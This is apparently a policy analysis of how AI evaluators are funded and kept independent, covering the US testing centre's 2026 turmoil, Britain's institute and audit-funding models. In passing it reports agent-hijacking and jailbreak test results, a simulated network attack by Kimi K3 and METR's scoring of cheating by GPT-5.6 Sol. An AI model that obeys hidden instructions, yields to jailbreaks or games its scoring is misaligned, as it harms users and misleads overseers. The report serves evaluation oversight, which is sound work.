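The medical evidence applies most directly to tests that developers run or buy. It gives good reason to expect those tests to favour the developer, but the risk ratios don't show by how much. Many sponsors run their own drug trials, so Cochrane's comparison is closer to a developer's internal testing than to METR's work, for which developers pay no fee. AI evaluators also have fewer settled methods than medical researchers, which leaves more room for interpretation, as METR's scoring of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

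The British survey is most relevant when a government tests something it has bought or promoted. An agency that uses a model has a stake in the results, much as a department does when its own programme is evaluated. It has less reason to protect a foreign model it doesn't use, and might even prefer a harsh report. The survey's result on research questions is a good reason to let evaluators propose their own tests, though it is weaker evidence than the randomised audit experiment in Gujarat.

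The medical review and the survey also suggest that a reviewer who checks only the finished report will miss much of a funder's influence. Cochrane's standard checks did not explain the bias in industry trials, and British officials had their most apparent effect before anyone collected data. To review an AI evaluation, someone would need to see the call for proposals, the tests the funder rejected and the earlier drafts. Even those records would not show the studies that researchers, like those at the CDC, decided not to attempt.

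## The American and British government testing bodies

The Commerce Department has run an AI testing office for three years without a statute that defines its work, so an administration can change the office at will. In 2026 the office lost two directors within three months. According to press reports, it was also ordered to stop publishing and began answering to the White House. Britain's testing institute has no founding statute either, but it has far more money and has continued to publish.

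### A new name and a new mission

The Biden administration created the American centre in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Leading developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published joint tests of two American models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

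In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that national security had long been a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre would still test models for dangerous capabilities, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also look for back doors in foreign models, follow the international competition in AI, and help guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

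Much of the testing work continued after the change. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the House bill to establish the centre in law, said at a hearing in January 2026 that the office had "many of the same functions" under both administrations (reported by the trade publication MeriTalk). But an office that opposes foreign regulation of American companies has a reason not to publish evidence that a foreign regulator could use against them. This is a conflict of interest in principle, though nobody has shown that it affected a test.

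At the same hearing, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supported putting the centre into law but said it should focus on technical standards. By October, according to press reports, he was one of two White House officials overseeing it.

### The reports on Chinese models

In September 2025 the centre published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's best. The centre also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those built on leading American models. When testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt meant to get round a model's safeguards),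 the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, quoted Lutnick before giving any of these figures. He said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". In the personal essay *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford objects that the evaluation contained no evidence of malicious code, back doors or stolen data. This is a fair criticism of the publicity, but it doesn't invalidate the test results, since a model can be easy to hijack without containing a back door.

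The centre's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, drew more technical criticism. The centre estimated that the model was about eight months behind the best American ones, while the tests DeepSeek chose suggested a gap of about two months.

To combine results from different benchmarks, the centre borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability *θᵢ*, and each task *j* has a difficulty *δⱼ*. The probability that the model solves the task is

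*p* = *σ*(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*)

where *σ* is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance. The centre found the abilities that best fitted the scores of 35 models, then put them on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The difference of 460 points means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 14 times as high. The eight-month figure came from comparing DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5, an American model of similar ability released about eight months earlier.

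Brand and Lambert (2026) argue in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* that three of the nine benchmarks explain most of the difference. The centre's scores support this claim. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 percentage points on those three and by no more than seven on any of the others. Two of the three were also the model's only tests in their subjects, cybersecurity and abstract reasoning, and the centre weighted its five subjects equally.

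All three benchmarks have drawbacks. The centre ran only some of the cybersecurity tasks on DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated the full score from them. It scored the abstract reasoning test differently from the public leaderboards. The third benchmark, PortBench, is the centre's own programming test, and it is private, which stops developers from training their models on it but also stops outsiders from checking it for mistakes. Brand and Lambert also object that the centre ran every model in a simple standard set-up, without the coding tools that developers train their models to use. Brand wrote most of the criticism, and Lambert thinks the closed models' real lead is larger than Brand does.

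An Epoch AI index puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. It compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, so it doesn't directly measure the gap between China and the United States. The centre's estimate looks high by comparison, but different tests and weightings often produce this kind of disagreement.

Other details make political manipulation of the result less likely. According to the CAISI (2026) evaluation, the centre committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results. The evaluation also found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. That was awkward for a department that promotes American technology, especially as the centre had reported a cost advantage for an American model the previous September.

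The choice of subjects is harder to defend. These are the evaluations of Chinese models that the centre published between September 2025 and July 2026:

| Published | Model | Main finding | Political censorship results |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | Behind American models on almost every benchmark | Yes |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | A modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 | Yes |
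| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind | No |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier | No |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, tested jointly with Britain | Well below the best models at cyberattacks | No |

American models appear in these reports only for comparison. The reports show how often jailbreaks succeed against Chinese models, but the centre has published no equivalent report focused on a new American model since it was renamed. This pattern fits the centre's instructions, because the administration's AI Action Plan specifically called for evaluations of Chinese models. It also fits the interests of a department that wants American companies to win customers abroad.

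The missing censorship results are more puzzling, since they would have embarrassed China. In December 2025 CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when it was questioned in Chinese and about 7% in English. Under the Action Plan, the centre was to publish such findings "as appropriate". The evaluation of 1 May contained no similar results. It predated the first reports of a halt in publication by five weeks, so the halt can't explain their absence. The centre may have stopped running the tests, or run them and kept the results private.

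### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre, then replaced him within days. A department official quoted in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction while Burns was still being onboarded. Others say he was already director and was removed four days into the job.

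According to the Washington Post, whose report MeriTalk summarised, officials removed Burns after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. The department has not confirmed that account. Burns did have possible conflicts of interest, because he would have overseen tests of models from two former employers, Anthropic and OpenAI. An ordinary remedy would have been to keep him out of decisions about those companies. If officials objected to Anthropic and not to OpenAI, they were probably more worried about his association with a company they disliked than about his impartiality.

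His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after about three months. The department confirmed his departure in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) and announced that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would also act as head of the centre. Raman still held both jobs in early November. Fall's reasons are not public, so his resignation is evidence of instability but not of interference.

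### The reported halt in publication

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models. The newspaper cited several people familiar with the matter (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The order itself is not public.

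A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order directing the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director would decide when to share those assessments with developers and researchers. Officials might therefore have stopped the centre's reports to keep dangerous details secret. That would be a good reason to withhold a working method of attack, but a much weaker reason to withhold a model's mathematics scores.

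Members of both parties objected. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, asking them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that outside researchers benefit from open findings and that the centre's work helps businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He addressed the letter to two White House officials and only copied in the Commerce Secretary, which suggests he already thought the White House was making the decision.

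Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August. Khanna (2026) asked why officials had removed Burns and Fall, why the centre had taken down information about its testing agreements with companies, and why it had been unable to publish its assessments. He also asked whether it would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship, and requested answers by 1 September. The letter cites press reports for most of these events, so it shows concern in Congress but adds no independent evidence that they happened.

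The centre's publications show that the halt was not total. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July but includes a company valuation from 17 July, so the final version must have appeared more than five weeks after the Journal's report. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed on 23 July. Either the order did not cover Chinese models, or officials relaxed it or made exceptions. The Associated Press nevertheless reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

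Neither July evaluation looks like propaganda. The centre described GLM-5.2's security as mixed. Publicly available hijacking attacks never succeeded against the model, and it refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved developing working attacks on software. The 21-page assessment describes the tests, the computing set-up and the limits of the method. The centre also reproduced two of the developer's results to check that it was running the model correctly.

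The Kimi K3 evaluation had a further safeguard because the American and British governments produced it together. If American officials had wanted to change the results, they would have needed the British to agree or stay quiet. Testers asked the model to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models.

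A halt in publication does not prove that anyone changed a result. Proof would require evidence such as an earlier draft, the original test records or testimony from someone who saw the change, and none has emerged. But the halt makes alterations harder to detect, because outsiders can't compare an unpublished evaluation with other evidence. Even if every result is accurate, the halt prevents businesses and researchers from using the findings.

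NIST itself still runs public tests. In July it started a separate voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers have never seen and makes the comparisons public. It began with models that interpret images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reported. Tests in these subjects are unlikely to embarrass a frontier developer or reveal a new weapon. The programme is consistent with the reported restrictions if officials object mainly to publishing what the most capable models can do.

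The department also weakened a general protection for its researchers on 19 August, when it issued a new scientific integrity policy that dropped earlier commitments against suppressing, delaying or altering data. In a September letter, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) criticised the change for its possible effect on economic and population statistics. The letter focuses on the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, but the policy applies across the department, which includes NIST and the testing centre. The earlier commitments were still in force in June, when the Journal reported the halt, so they did not prevent it if the report was correct.

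### A move towards the White House

The centre was renamed again in the autumn, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 12 October the news website The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), a senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre. Their involvement would therefore date from about April, the month Burns lost the job.

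The Associated Press (AP) described a looser arrangement on 8 November. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the AP that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News carried the story as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The two accounts agree on the direction of the change but leave its terms unclear, including whether anyone at the White House must approve a report.

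The evidence for the main events of 2026 varies in strength.

| Event | Official statements and documents | Press accounts, mostly from unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Burns replaced in April | Commerce said it had chosen Fall instead | His work for Anthropic was the reason |
| Fall left in July | Commerce confirmed it and named an acting head | No established reason |
| Publication halted in June | Two members of Congress asked about it; two evaluations appeared afterwards | Officials ordered the centre to stop |
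| Closer White House control in the autumn | No public order | Three officials would move; staff would report informally |
| Results altered | No evidence | No account of a specific case |

Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others expected the centre to gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president.

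The centre did need more influence. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, it had apparently tested one of Anthropic's most capable models only days before the administration restricted them in June. Yet its results seem to have had little effect on the decision, which cabinet members, White House staff and business leaders fought over. A White House official told The Information that the reason for the move was coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Test results are more likely to reach the people making such decisions if the testers work nearby.

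Extra funding is less certain because Congress sets the centre's regular budget. The White House could request an increase, but it could have done that without changing the reporting line.

Both predictions can come true. An office can become more useful to the president while telling the public less, since advisers usually advise in private. The same officials would then decide how to respond to a dangerous model and whether to publish the test that revealed the danger. If they had chosen to do nothing, they would have a strong reason to keep the result secret.

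The arrangement also depends heavily on individuals. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup* that Cairncross lost his White House post in November to the Pentagon's chief information officer. Cairncross was one of the centre's two reported overseers, and he left within six weeks of the first report that he would supervise its officials.

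### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, inside the government's technology department and without an act of Parliament. Like the American centre, it cannot compel a developer to hand over a model. Legally, it had no more protection from ministers than the American centre had from the Commerce Secretary.

In February 2025 British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. They said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, objected that the government had explicitly removed bias from the institute's work. On the same day as the renaming, the government announced a partnership with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the institute tests.

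The objection is serious, because a biased model can harm many people without helping anyone build a weapon. But ministers announced the narrower remit, so critics could dispute it and other researchers could take up the subject. The American centre stopped publishing censorship results without a comparable announcement, which left Congress to ask whether the testing had ended.

The British institute is also close to its head of government. According to Transformer, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 it appointed a former official of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, as interim director. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulation elsewhere in government. Transformer treats these ties as a source of influence. They weaken the argument that any link between the White House and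 the American centre must corrupt the centre's work, but the British institute has published regularly while maintaining its ties.

The British institute, also known as UK AISI, published its own cybersecurity results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in July 2026 and announced that it would test Kimi K3 in the same way. Transformer reported that the developers' documents accompanying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. These documents probably understate the centre's work, because the companies chose what to mention and some American findings may be classified.

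#### How much larger is the British budget?

Published comparisons put the British budget at six, eight or ten times the American one. These ratios differ mostly because the sources count the American money differently.

The British institute has reported funding of £66 million a year, or about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. Congress gives the American centre $10 million a year. In 2026 the centre could also use about $5 million from a government technology fund, half of a $10 million loan spread over two years.

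| Source | Stated ratio | American budget used | Implied British budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | About 8 to 1 | $10 million | About $80 million |
| Transformer | Almost 6 to 1 | About $15 million | Almost $90 million |
| Software & Information Industry Association | 10 to 1 | Not stated; $10 million assumed | $100 million |

Britain's $88 million budget is 8.8 times the $10 million that Congress regularly provides and 5.9 times the $15 million the centre had available in 2026. The Associated Press and Transformer are therefore describing roughly the same British budget. The industry association's ratio, in Office of Senator Young's *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), looks like a generous rounding by a group that was arguing for more American funding. The loan is a poor basis for hiring permanent staff because it is temporary.

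The staff figures are harder to reconcile. The industry association said in February that the British body had ten times as many staff as the American centre, while Transformer said in July that it had more than three times as many. One may have counted only technical staff and the other all employees, but neither explains its method. The later figure fits better with the American centre's ability to run large evaluations.

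#### Grants to outside researchers

The British institute also funds outside research. In 2024 it announced £8.5 million for work on how society can withstand the risks of AI. In 2025 it launched the Alignment Project with £15 million to fund research on keeping advanced AI under control.

These grants give Britain access to a wider range of researchers than the institute could employ. They also give it influence over organisations that might criticise its testing. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services are among the Alignment Project's backers, so some of the money comes from companies with an interest in the results. Research on general methods carries less risk of bias than a test of a backer's own model, but grantees may still hope for more support from the same companies. The American centre's budget leaves little room for a comparable programme.

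### How the EU buys evaluations

The European Commission's AI Office relies more on contractors. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical work, divided into six lots covering risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control over AI systems. Contracting lets the office use specialists it might struggle to hire, and with competitive bidding, losing applicants can check the decision against published criteria.

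The buyer still chooses the subjects, and a contract usually gives it more control over the finished work than a research grant does.

Unlike its American and British counterparts, the EU's AI Office has statutory authority for its testing. The AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, demand access to them and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine developers that refuse access. The experts must be independent of AI providers, but the law does not similarly require them to be independent of the Commission, and its provision on evaluations does not require anyone to publish the results.

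### What a statute would have changed

A law listing the American centre's functions would have limited the 2025 change of mission. Lutnick could still have chosen a new slogan and favoured some tests over others, but he could not have dropped a required function without breaking the law. Most of the testing continued anyway, so such a law would probably have made little practical difference in 2025.

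A statute like H.R. 9363, the House bill to establish the centre, would not have protected Burns, because the Commerce Secretary could still appoint and dismiss the director. A fixed term with limited grounds for dismissal might have made officials give a reason. But it would have helped only if Burns had already taken office, which is disputed, and no law could have made Fall stay.

The reported halt would also have been legal under H.R. 9363, which lets the director decide whether to publish. The bill might even have strengthened the administration's position, since officials could have argued that Congress had deliberately granted that discretion. Budd and Khanna could have complained of a legal failure only if the law had required publication, and such a requirement would have needed an exception for dangerous information.

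The bill would have placed the centre within NIST, making it harder to transfer formally to the White House. But agencies regularly lend staff to the White House, and an informal request to consult Kratsios would not have changed the centre's legal position. To protect the centre's findings, Congress would have to specify who may approve or delay a report, as well as which department employs the people who write it.

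Legal status would not have raised the American body's budget to Britain's level either. H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year, and Transformer reports that a House rule on spending limits stopped members from formally proposing more.

Britain's testing institute has been able to publish regularly without a statute while ministers support it, but this doesn't show what would happen under a government that wanted it to be quiet. The two countries also differ in budget, staff and political system, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of legal status.

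A British statute would have made the clearest difference to access. With a legal right to test the final version of GPT-5.5, the institute could have checked OpenAI's statement that it had fixed the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The EU has given the Commission that kind of right, though a contractor that uses it may still need the Commission's permission to tell anyone what it found.

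## Ways to pay evaluators without controlling them

Whoever pays for an evaluation usually decides how much to spend, which evaluator gets the money and which model it tests. A developer that hires its own auditor makes all three decisions, and so does an agency that buys tests by contract. The main proposals for paying evaluators are meant to divide these decisions among people who don't share an interest in the result. Similar arrangements in pollution control, medicine and accounting have had mixed results.

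### Taking the choice of auditor away from polluters

The best evidence that such a division can work comes from the Gujarat experiment, in which Duflo and colleagues changed how industrial plants were audited for pollution. The existing system had many safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to requalify every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify an auditor that filed false reports.

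These rules did not stop plants from buying good results. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or roughly $200 to $300. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. At the lower price, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

For about half of the 473 plants in the trial, the researchers replaced this market with random assignment, a fixed fee from a central pool, and rechecks of the auditors' readings. In the second year, they added a bonus for accuracy. The fixed fee was 45,000 rupees, while other plants reported paying an average of 24,000. For the rechecks, called back-checks, staff from independent engineering colleges visited unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

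To measure accuracy, the researchers divided the gap between the auditor's reading and the back-check reading for each pollutant by the standard deviation of the back-check readings, so they could average the gaps across pollutants. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000.

Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new arrangement made such false reports about 80% less likely and raised the pollution levels that auditors reported by 50% to 70%. The plants then reduced their actual pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of that reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties.

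Some audit firms worked under both arrangements in the same year. They reported more truthfully for plants in the new scheme than for their ordinary clients, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

The researchers tested these changes only as a package, and they argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still attract customers. Without an adequate fee, an honest auditor couldn't afford to take the measurements. The researchers also found some evidence from outside the randomised comparison that the accuracy bonus helped by itself.

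The incentive that random assignment removes is easy to calculate. Let *f* be an auditor's fee, *q*ₗ the chance that a client hires it again after a lenient report, and *q*ₕ the chance after a harsh one. The expected value of being lenient is

*f* × (*q*ₗ − *q*ₕ)

Suppose an auditor's next contract pays $500,000, and the auditor has a 90% chance of being rehired if it is lenient and a 40% chance if it is strict. Leniency then raises its expected income by $250,000. If a lottery picks the next auditor instead, leniency doesn't change the auditor's chance of being rehired, so it has no financial reason to be lenient to win the next contract.

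A lottery would be fairly easy to copy in AI evaluation, but back-checks would be harder. Two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers, whereas an AI result can depend heavily on the scoring rule, as METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol showed. A second evaluator could catch a coding error or an undisclosed change to the scoring, but could not settle which scoring rule was right. A bonus for matching the second evaluator might therefore reward conformity. Back-checks would work best for checking whether a result is reproducible, with disputes about interpretation left open.

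The researchers also raised the money for the central pool themselves, so polluters had no chance to withhold contributions or lobby to shrink it.

### Direct grants and grants through an intermediary

A direct federal grant is the simplest design. Congress appropriates the money, an agency picks the evaluators, and they test models within the topics the agency sets. Developers have no say over the money, but the agency still controls topics, selection and renewal, which makes grantees cautious.

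An agency can give up some of this power by making one large grant to an intermediary that picks the studies. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the car industry have done this for air pollution research since 1980 through a nonprofit, the Health Effects Institute (HEI). The *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists the EPA and 19 makers of vehicles and engines as sponsors of the institute's research programme. The government and the industry have traditionally each provided about half of its core budget.

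The sponsors help choose the priorities in the institute's five-year plan. A research committee of outside scientists then invites proposals, selects studies and oversees them. The institute's board checks the selection process before giving final approval. A separate review committee assesses each finished study and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses, so the scientists who chose a study don't make the final judgment on whether it succeeded. The federal record of the EPA's latest grant, reproduced by HigherGov, describes these steps. The grant provides $15 million from September 2025 to August 2030 and should support 20 to 40 studies.

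The institute's best-known work produced a result that its industrial sponsors had reason to dislike. Two studies had linked fine particles in the air to early death, and lawmakers and industry groups questioned them because they supported the 1997 air quality standards. The institute organised an independent reanalysis, which confirmed the original findings in 2000. Carmakers could hardly dismiss it as the work of a hostile regulator, because they had helped to fund the institute. This is a single success that the institute highlights in its own annual report, so it doesn't show how often sponsors have influenced the choice of topics.

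Joint funding works best when the funders want different answers, as a regulator and the companies it regulates often do. The Commerce Department and AI developers have more interests in common, because the department promotes American technology abroad. Even the EPA's position can shift. The record of the 2025 grant lists three agency goals that the grant serves, including clean air and "Protecting and bringing back American auto jobs", though this may be only a label that officials had to attach. If a government comes to share an industry's interests, giving the two equal control of a fund no longer does much to keep it balanced.

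The institute depends on a federal grant for much of its budget. If the EPA cancelled the grant, the committees could still choose studies freely but would have less money to pay for them.

### Fees outside the annual budget

Congress could instead charge an industry a fee and let a public body spend the money without a new appropriation each year. The fee clause in the June draft of the Great American AI Act would do this on a small scale. The funding would continue unless Congress changed the law, so legislators who dislike a finding would have to win a vote to stop it, rather than just let an annual appropriation lapse.

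#### PCORI

The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI) is one of the better-protected examples. Congress created it in 2010 as a nonprofit outside the government. It funds comparisons of medical treatments, the kind of research that helped get AHCPR into trouble with back surgeons in the 1990s. Its money comes from a trust fund, into which health insurers and employers that insure their own staff pay a yearly fee of a few dollars per person covered. The Treasury adds amounts the law sets years in advance.

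The Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office, appoints nearly all of PCORI's board. The president cannot dismiss the Comptroller General, who serves a 15-year term, so a president who disliked a PCORI study would have no quick way to replace the board. The law reserves board seats for patients, doctors, insurers, and drug and device makers, among others.

PCORI has funded work that few companies would pay for. One trial compared two doses of aspirin in about 15,000 people with heart disease and found no significant difference in deaths and hospital stays for heart attack or stroke. Aspirin is cheap and many companies make it, so no manufacturer had much to gain from the result.

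This design still leaves Congress with influence. The founding law bars PCORI from using a fixed cost per year of healthy life to decide which treatments to recommend, which kept it away from one of the most contentious questions in medicine. In 2019 Congress renewed the funding for ten years, so PCORI's opponents can try to end or change it in 2029. An evaluator funded for ten years could finish several rounds of work between renewals, but it would know that Congress would decide on its funding again.

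#### The audit regulator

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of listed companies, also relies on compulsory fees. Listed companies and securities brokers pay most of its costs, so it doesn't need an annual appropriation. But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints the board's members, approves its budget and, since a Supreme Court decision in 2010, has been able to dismiss members at will.

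The SEC has recently used these powers. It replaced all but one of the board's members, cut the board's budget and required large staff reductions, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). George Kramer, who wrote the post, spent 12 years in the board's legal office. In 2025, the House also included a provision to abolish the board in a large tax and spending bill, but the Senate removed it.

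Kramer suspects that the pressure has affected the board's findings. The board found serious deficiencies in 26% of the audits it inspected at the four largest firms in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. At Ernst & Young the rate fell from 28% to 5% in a year, a drop far too large to be chance. A firm may challenge a draft inspection report before the board, then ask the SEC to review the final version before publication. A law firm advised in July 2026 that there had "never been a better time" to contest findings. The previous year's reports on the four firms all had the same date, but the dates of the latest reports span nine weeks. Kramer thinks successful challenges could explain the spread.

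He acknowledges that he is speculating without direct evidence, because the law keeps the process confidential. The firms' audits may also have improved, as the rates had already been falling. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), which represents the profession, presents the results as an improvement and reports an average deficiency rate of 13% for the six largest firms, based on 312 audits. That average implies that the four largest firms did considerably better than the other two, which would fit either better work or gentler treatment.

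The doubt itself is damaging. The board published a staff study to explain the big improvement it reported the year before, but it did not publish one this time. Readers now cannot tell whether the audits got better or the inspections got weaker.

A fee on AI developers would have the same weakness if the Commerce Secretary appointed the board that spent it, approved the board's budget and heard developers' complaints about draft reports. PCORI's method of appointment would be safer. Neither precedent covers who assigns the work, though. Congress could collect a compulsory fee from developers and still let each pick its own evaluator.

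### A fund that developers pay into

In 2025 Koivula and Tlaie proposed a common fund that could start without waiting for legislation. Each leading developer would contribute a share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, including data centres and chips. They suggest 0.05%, or about $10 million to $50 million a year for a top company at the spending levels of the time. If six companies each paid that much, the fund would collect $60 million to $300 million a year, well above the $20 million that H.R. 9363 would authorise for the federal testing office.

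The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. An independent nonprofit would then run the fund, with advice from companies and civil society groups. The nonprofit would decide which evaluators qualified, choose one for each assessment and pay it. Evaluators would rotate after a set period and have a protected channel for reporting interference by a company. The AI Safety Fund initially had a similar arrangement, in which the nonprofit Meridian Institute managed developers' and donors' money.

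This plan breaks the link between a developer's payment and its own auditor, but leaves developers with collective influence. Because contributions rise with spending, the developer that spends the most would contribute the most. Suppose it provides $50 million of a $150 million fund. It could not dismiss an evaluator, but the fund's managers would know that they might lose a third of the budget if it left. Companies could also press for a narrow list of approved tests, which would benefit them all. A law that made contributions compulsory would remove the threat to leave, and the nonprofit could limit the companies' influence on the tests by keeping them off its board.

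Rotating evaluators is useful only if the company doesn't choose the replacement. Gujarat's auditors already faced a three-year limit, but they still filed false reports, because a plant that lost one lenient auditor could hire another.

Anthropic (2026) published a less specific plan in June in its policy framework for advanced AI. It would require large developers to engage at least one independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The government would either provide funding or arrange a pool, so that evaluators didn't depend on any one developer. Evaluators would have to certify their independence and disclose their funding, shareholdings and board positions. They would publish a review of the developer's latest risk report, and could criticise the company's conduct as long as they protected confidential information.

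To stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator, government agencies could rate evaluators on criteria fixed in advance, such as the rigour of their public reasoning. A lottery could then assign highly rated evaluators to developers, "particularly in high-stakes cases". Developers would presumably still choose their evaluators in other cases. Anthropic would be subject to these rules, so it has an interest in their details. Several of the rules would nonetheless make it harder for Anthropic to control reviews of its own work.

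The ratings would give the government a new way to influence evaluators. An agency could not order an evaluator to change a report, but it could give the evaluator a low score for rigour, which would keep it from being chosen in the lottery. Fixing the criteria in advance makes this harder to do openly but doesn't prevent it. People can honestly disagree about how rigorous an argument is, so an official who wanted to punish an evaluator could choose the less generous reading.

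Lotteries also need enough entrants. If only two organisations can test a model for deception, each will test any given developer about half the time, and the developer can try to win over both. In the narrowest fields, random assignment wouldn't offer much protection until the fund had paid for new specialists.

### A clearinghouse for audits

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) combines a pool, a licence and neutral assignment in one federal body. Garcia and Siegel Singh, who wrote the proposal, would have Congress create a clearinghouse that works roughly as follows:

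1. Developers that opt in pay a fee.
2. The clearinghouse accredits audit firms that meet minimum standards.
3. When a developer needs an audit, the clearinghouse assigns an accredited firm.
4. The fees pay for the auditors and help new firms to enter the market.

The developer would pay the auditor but not choose it, so the auditor would have no reason to please the developer in the hope of repeat business. Support for new firms would also address the shortage of evaluators.

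The fee is the weakest part of the plan because it is optional. Developers that expect a bad audit have the most reason to stay out, so the companies that join might be those that need auditing least. The government could require membership of any company that sells AI to federal agencies, or Congress could require it of the largest developers. Either requirement would also make the fee income more predictable.

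Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, including *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerned the president's power to dismiss members of independent commissions. They expect more partisan influence on agencies, and conclude that Congress should have agencies oversee private auditors rather than conduct the audits themselves. This would keep officials away from the tests. But the clearinghouse would also be a federal body, so the same influence could affect whom it accredits and how it assigns them. The proposal also cites the oversight of financial auditors as a model, and the recent changes at the PCAOB suggest that Congress would need to improve on it.

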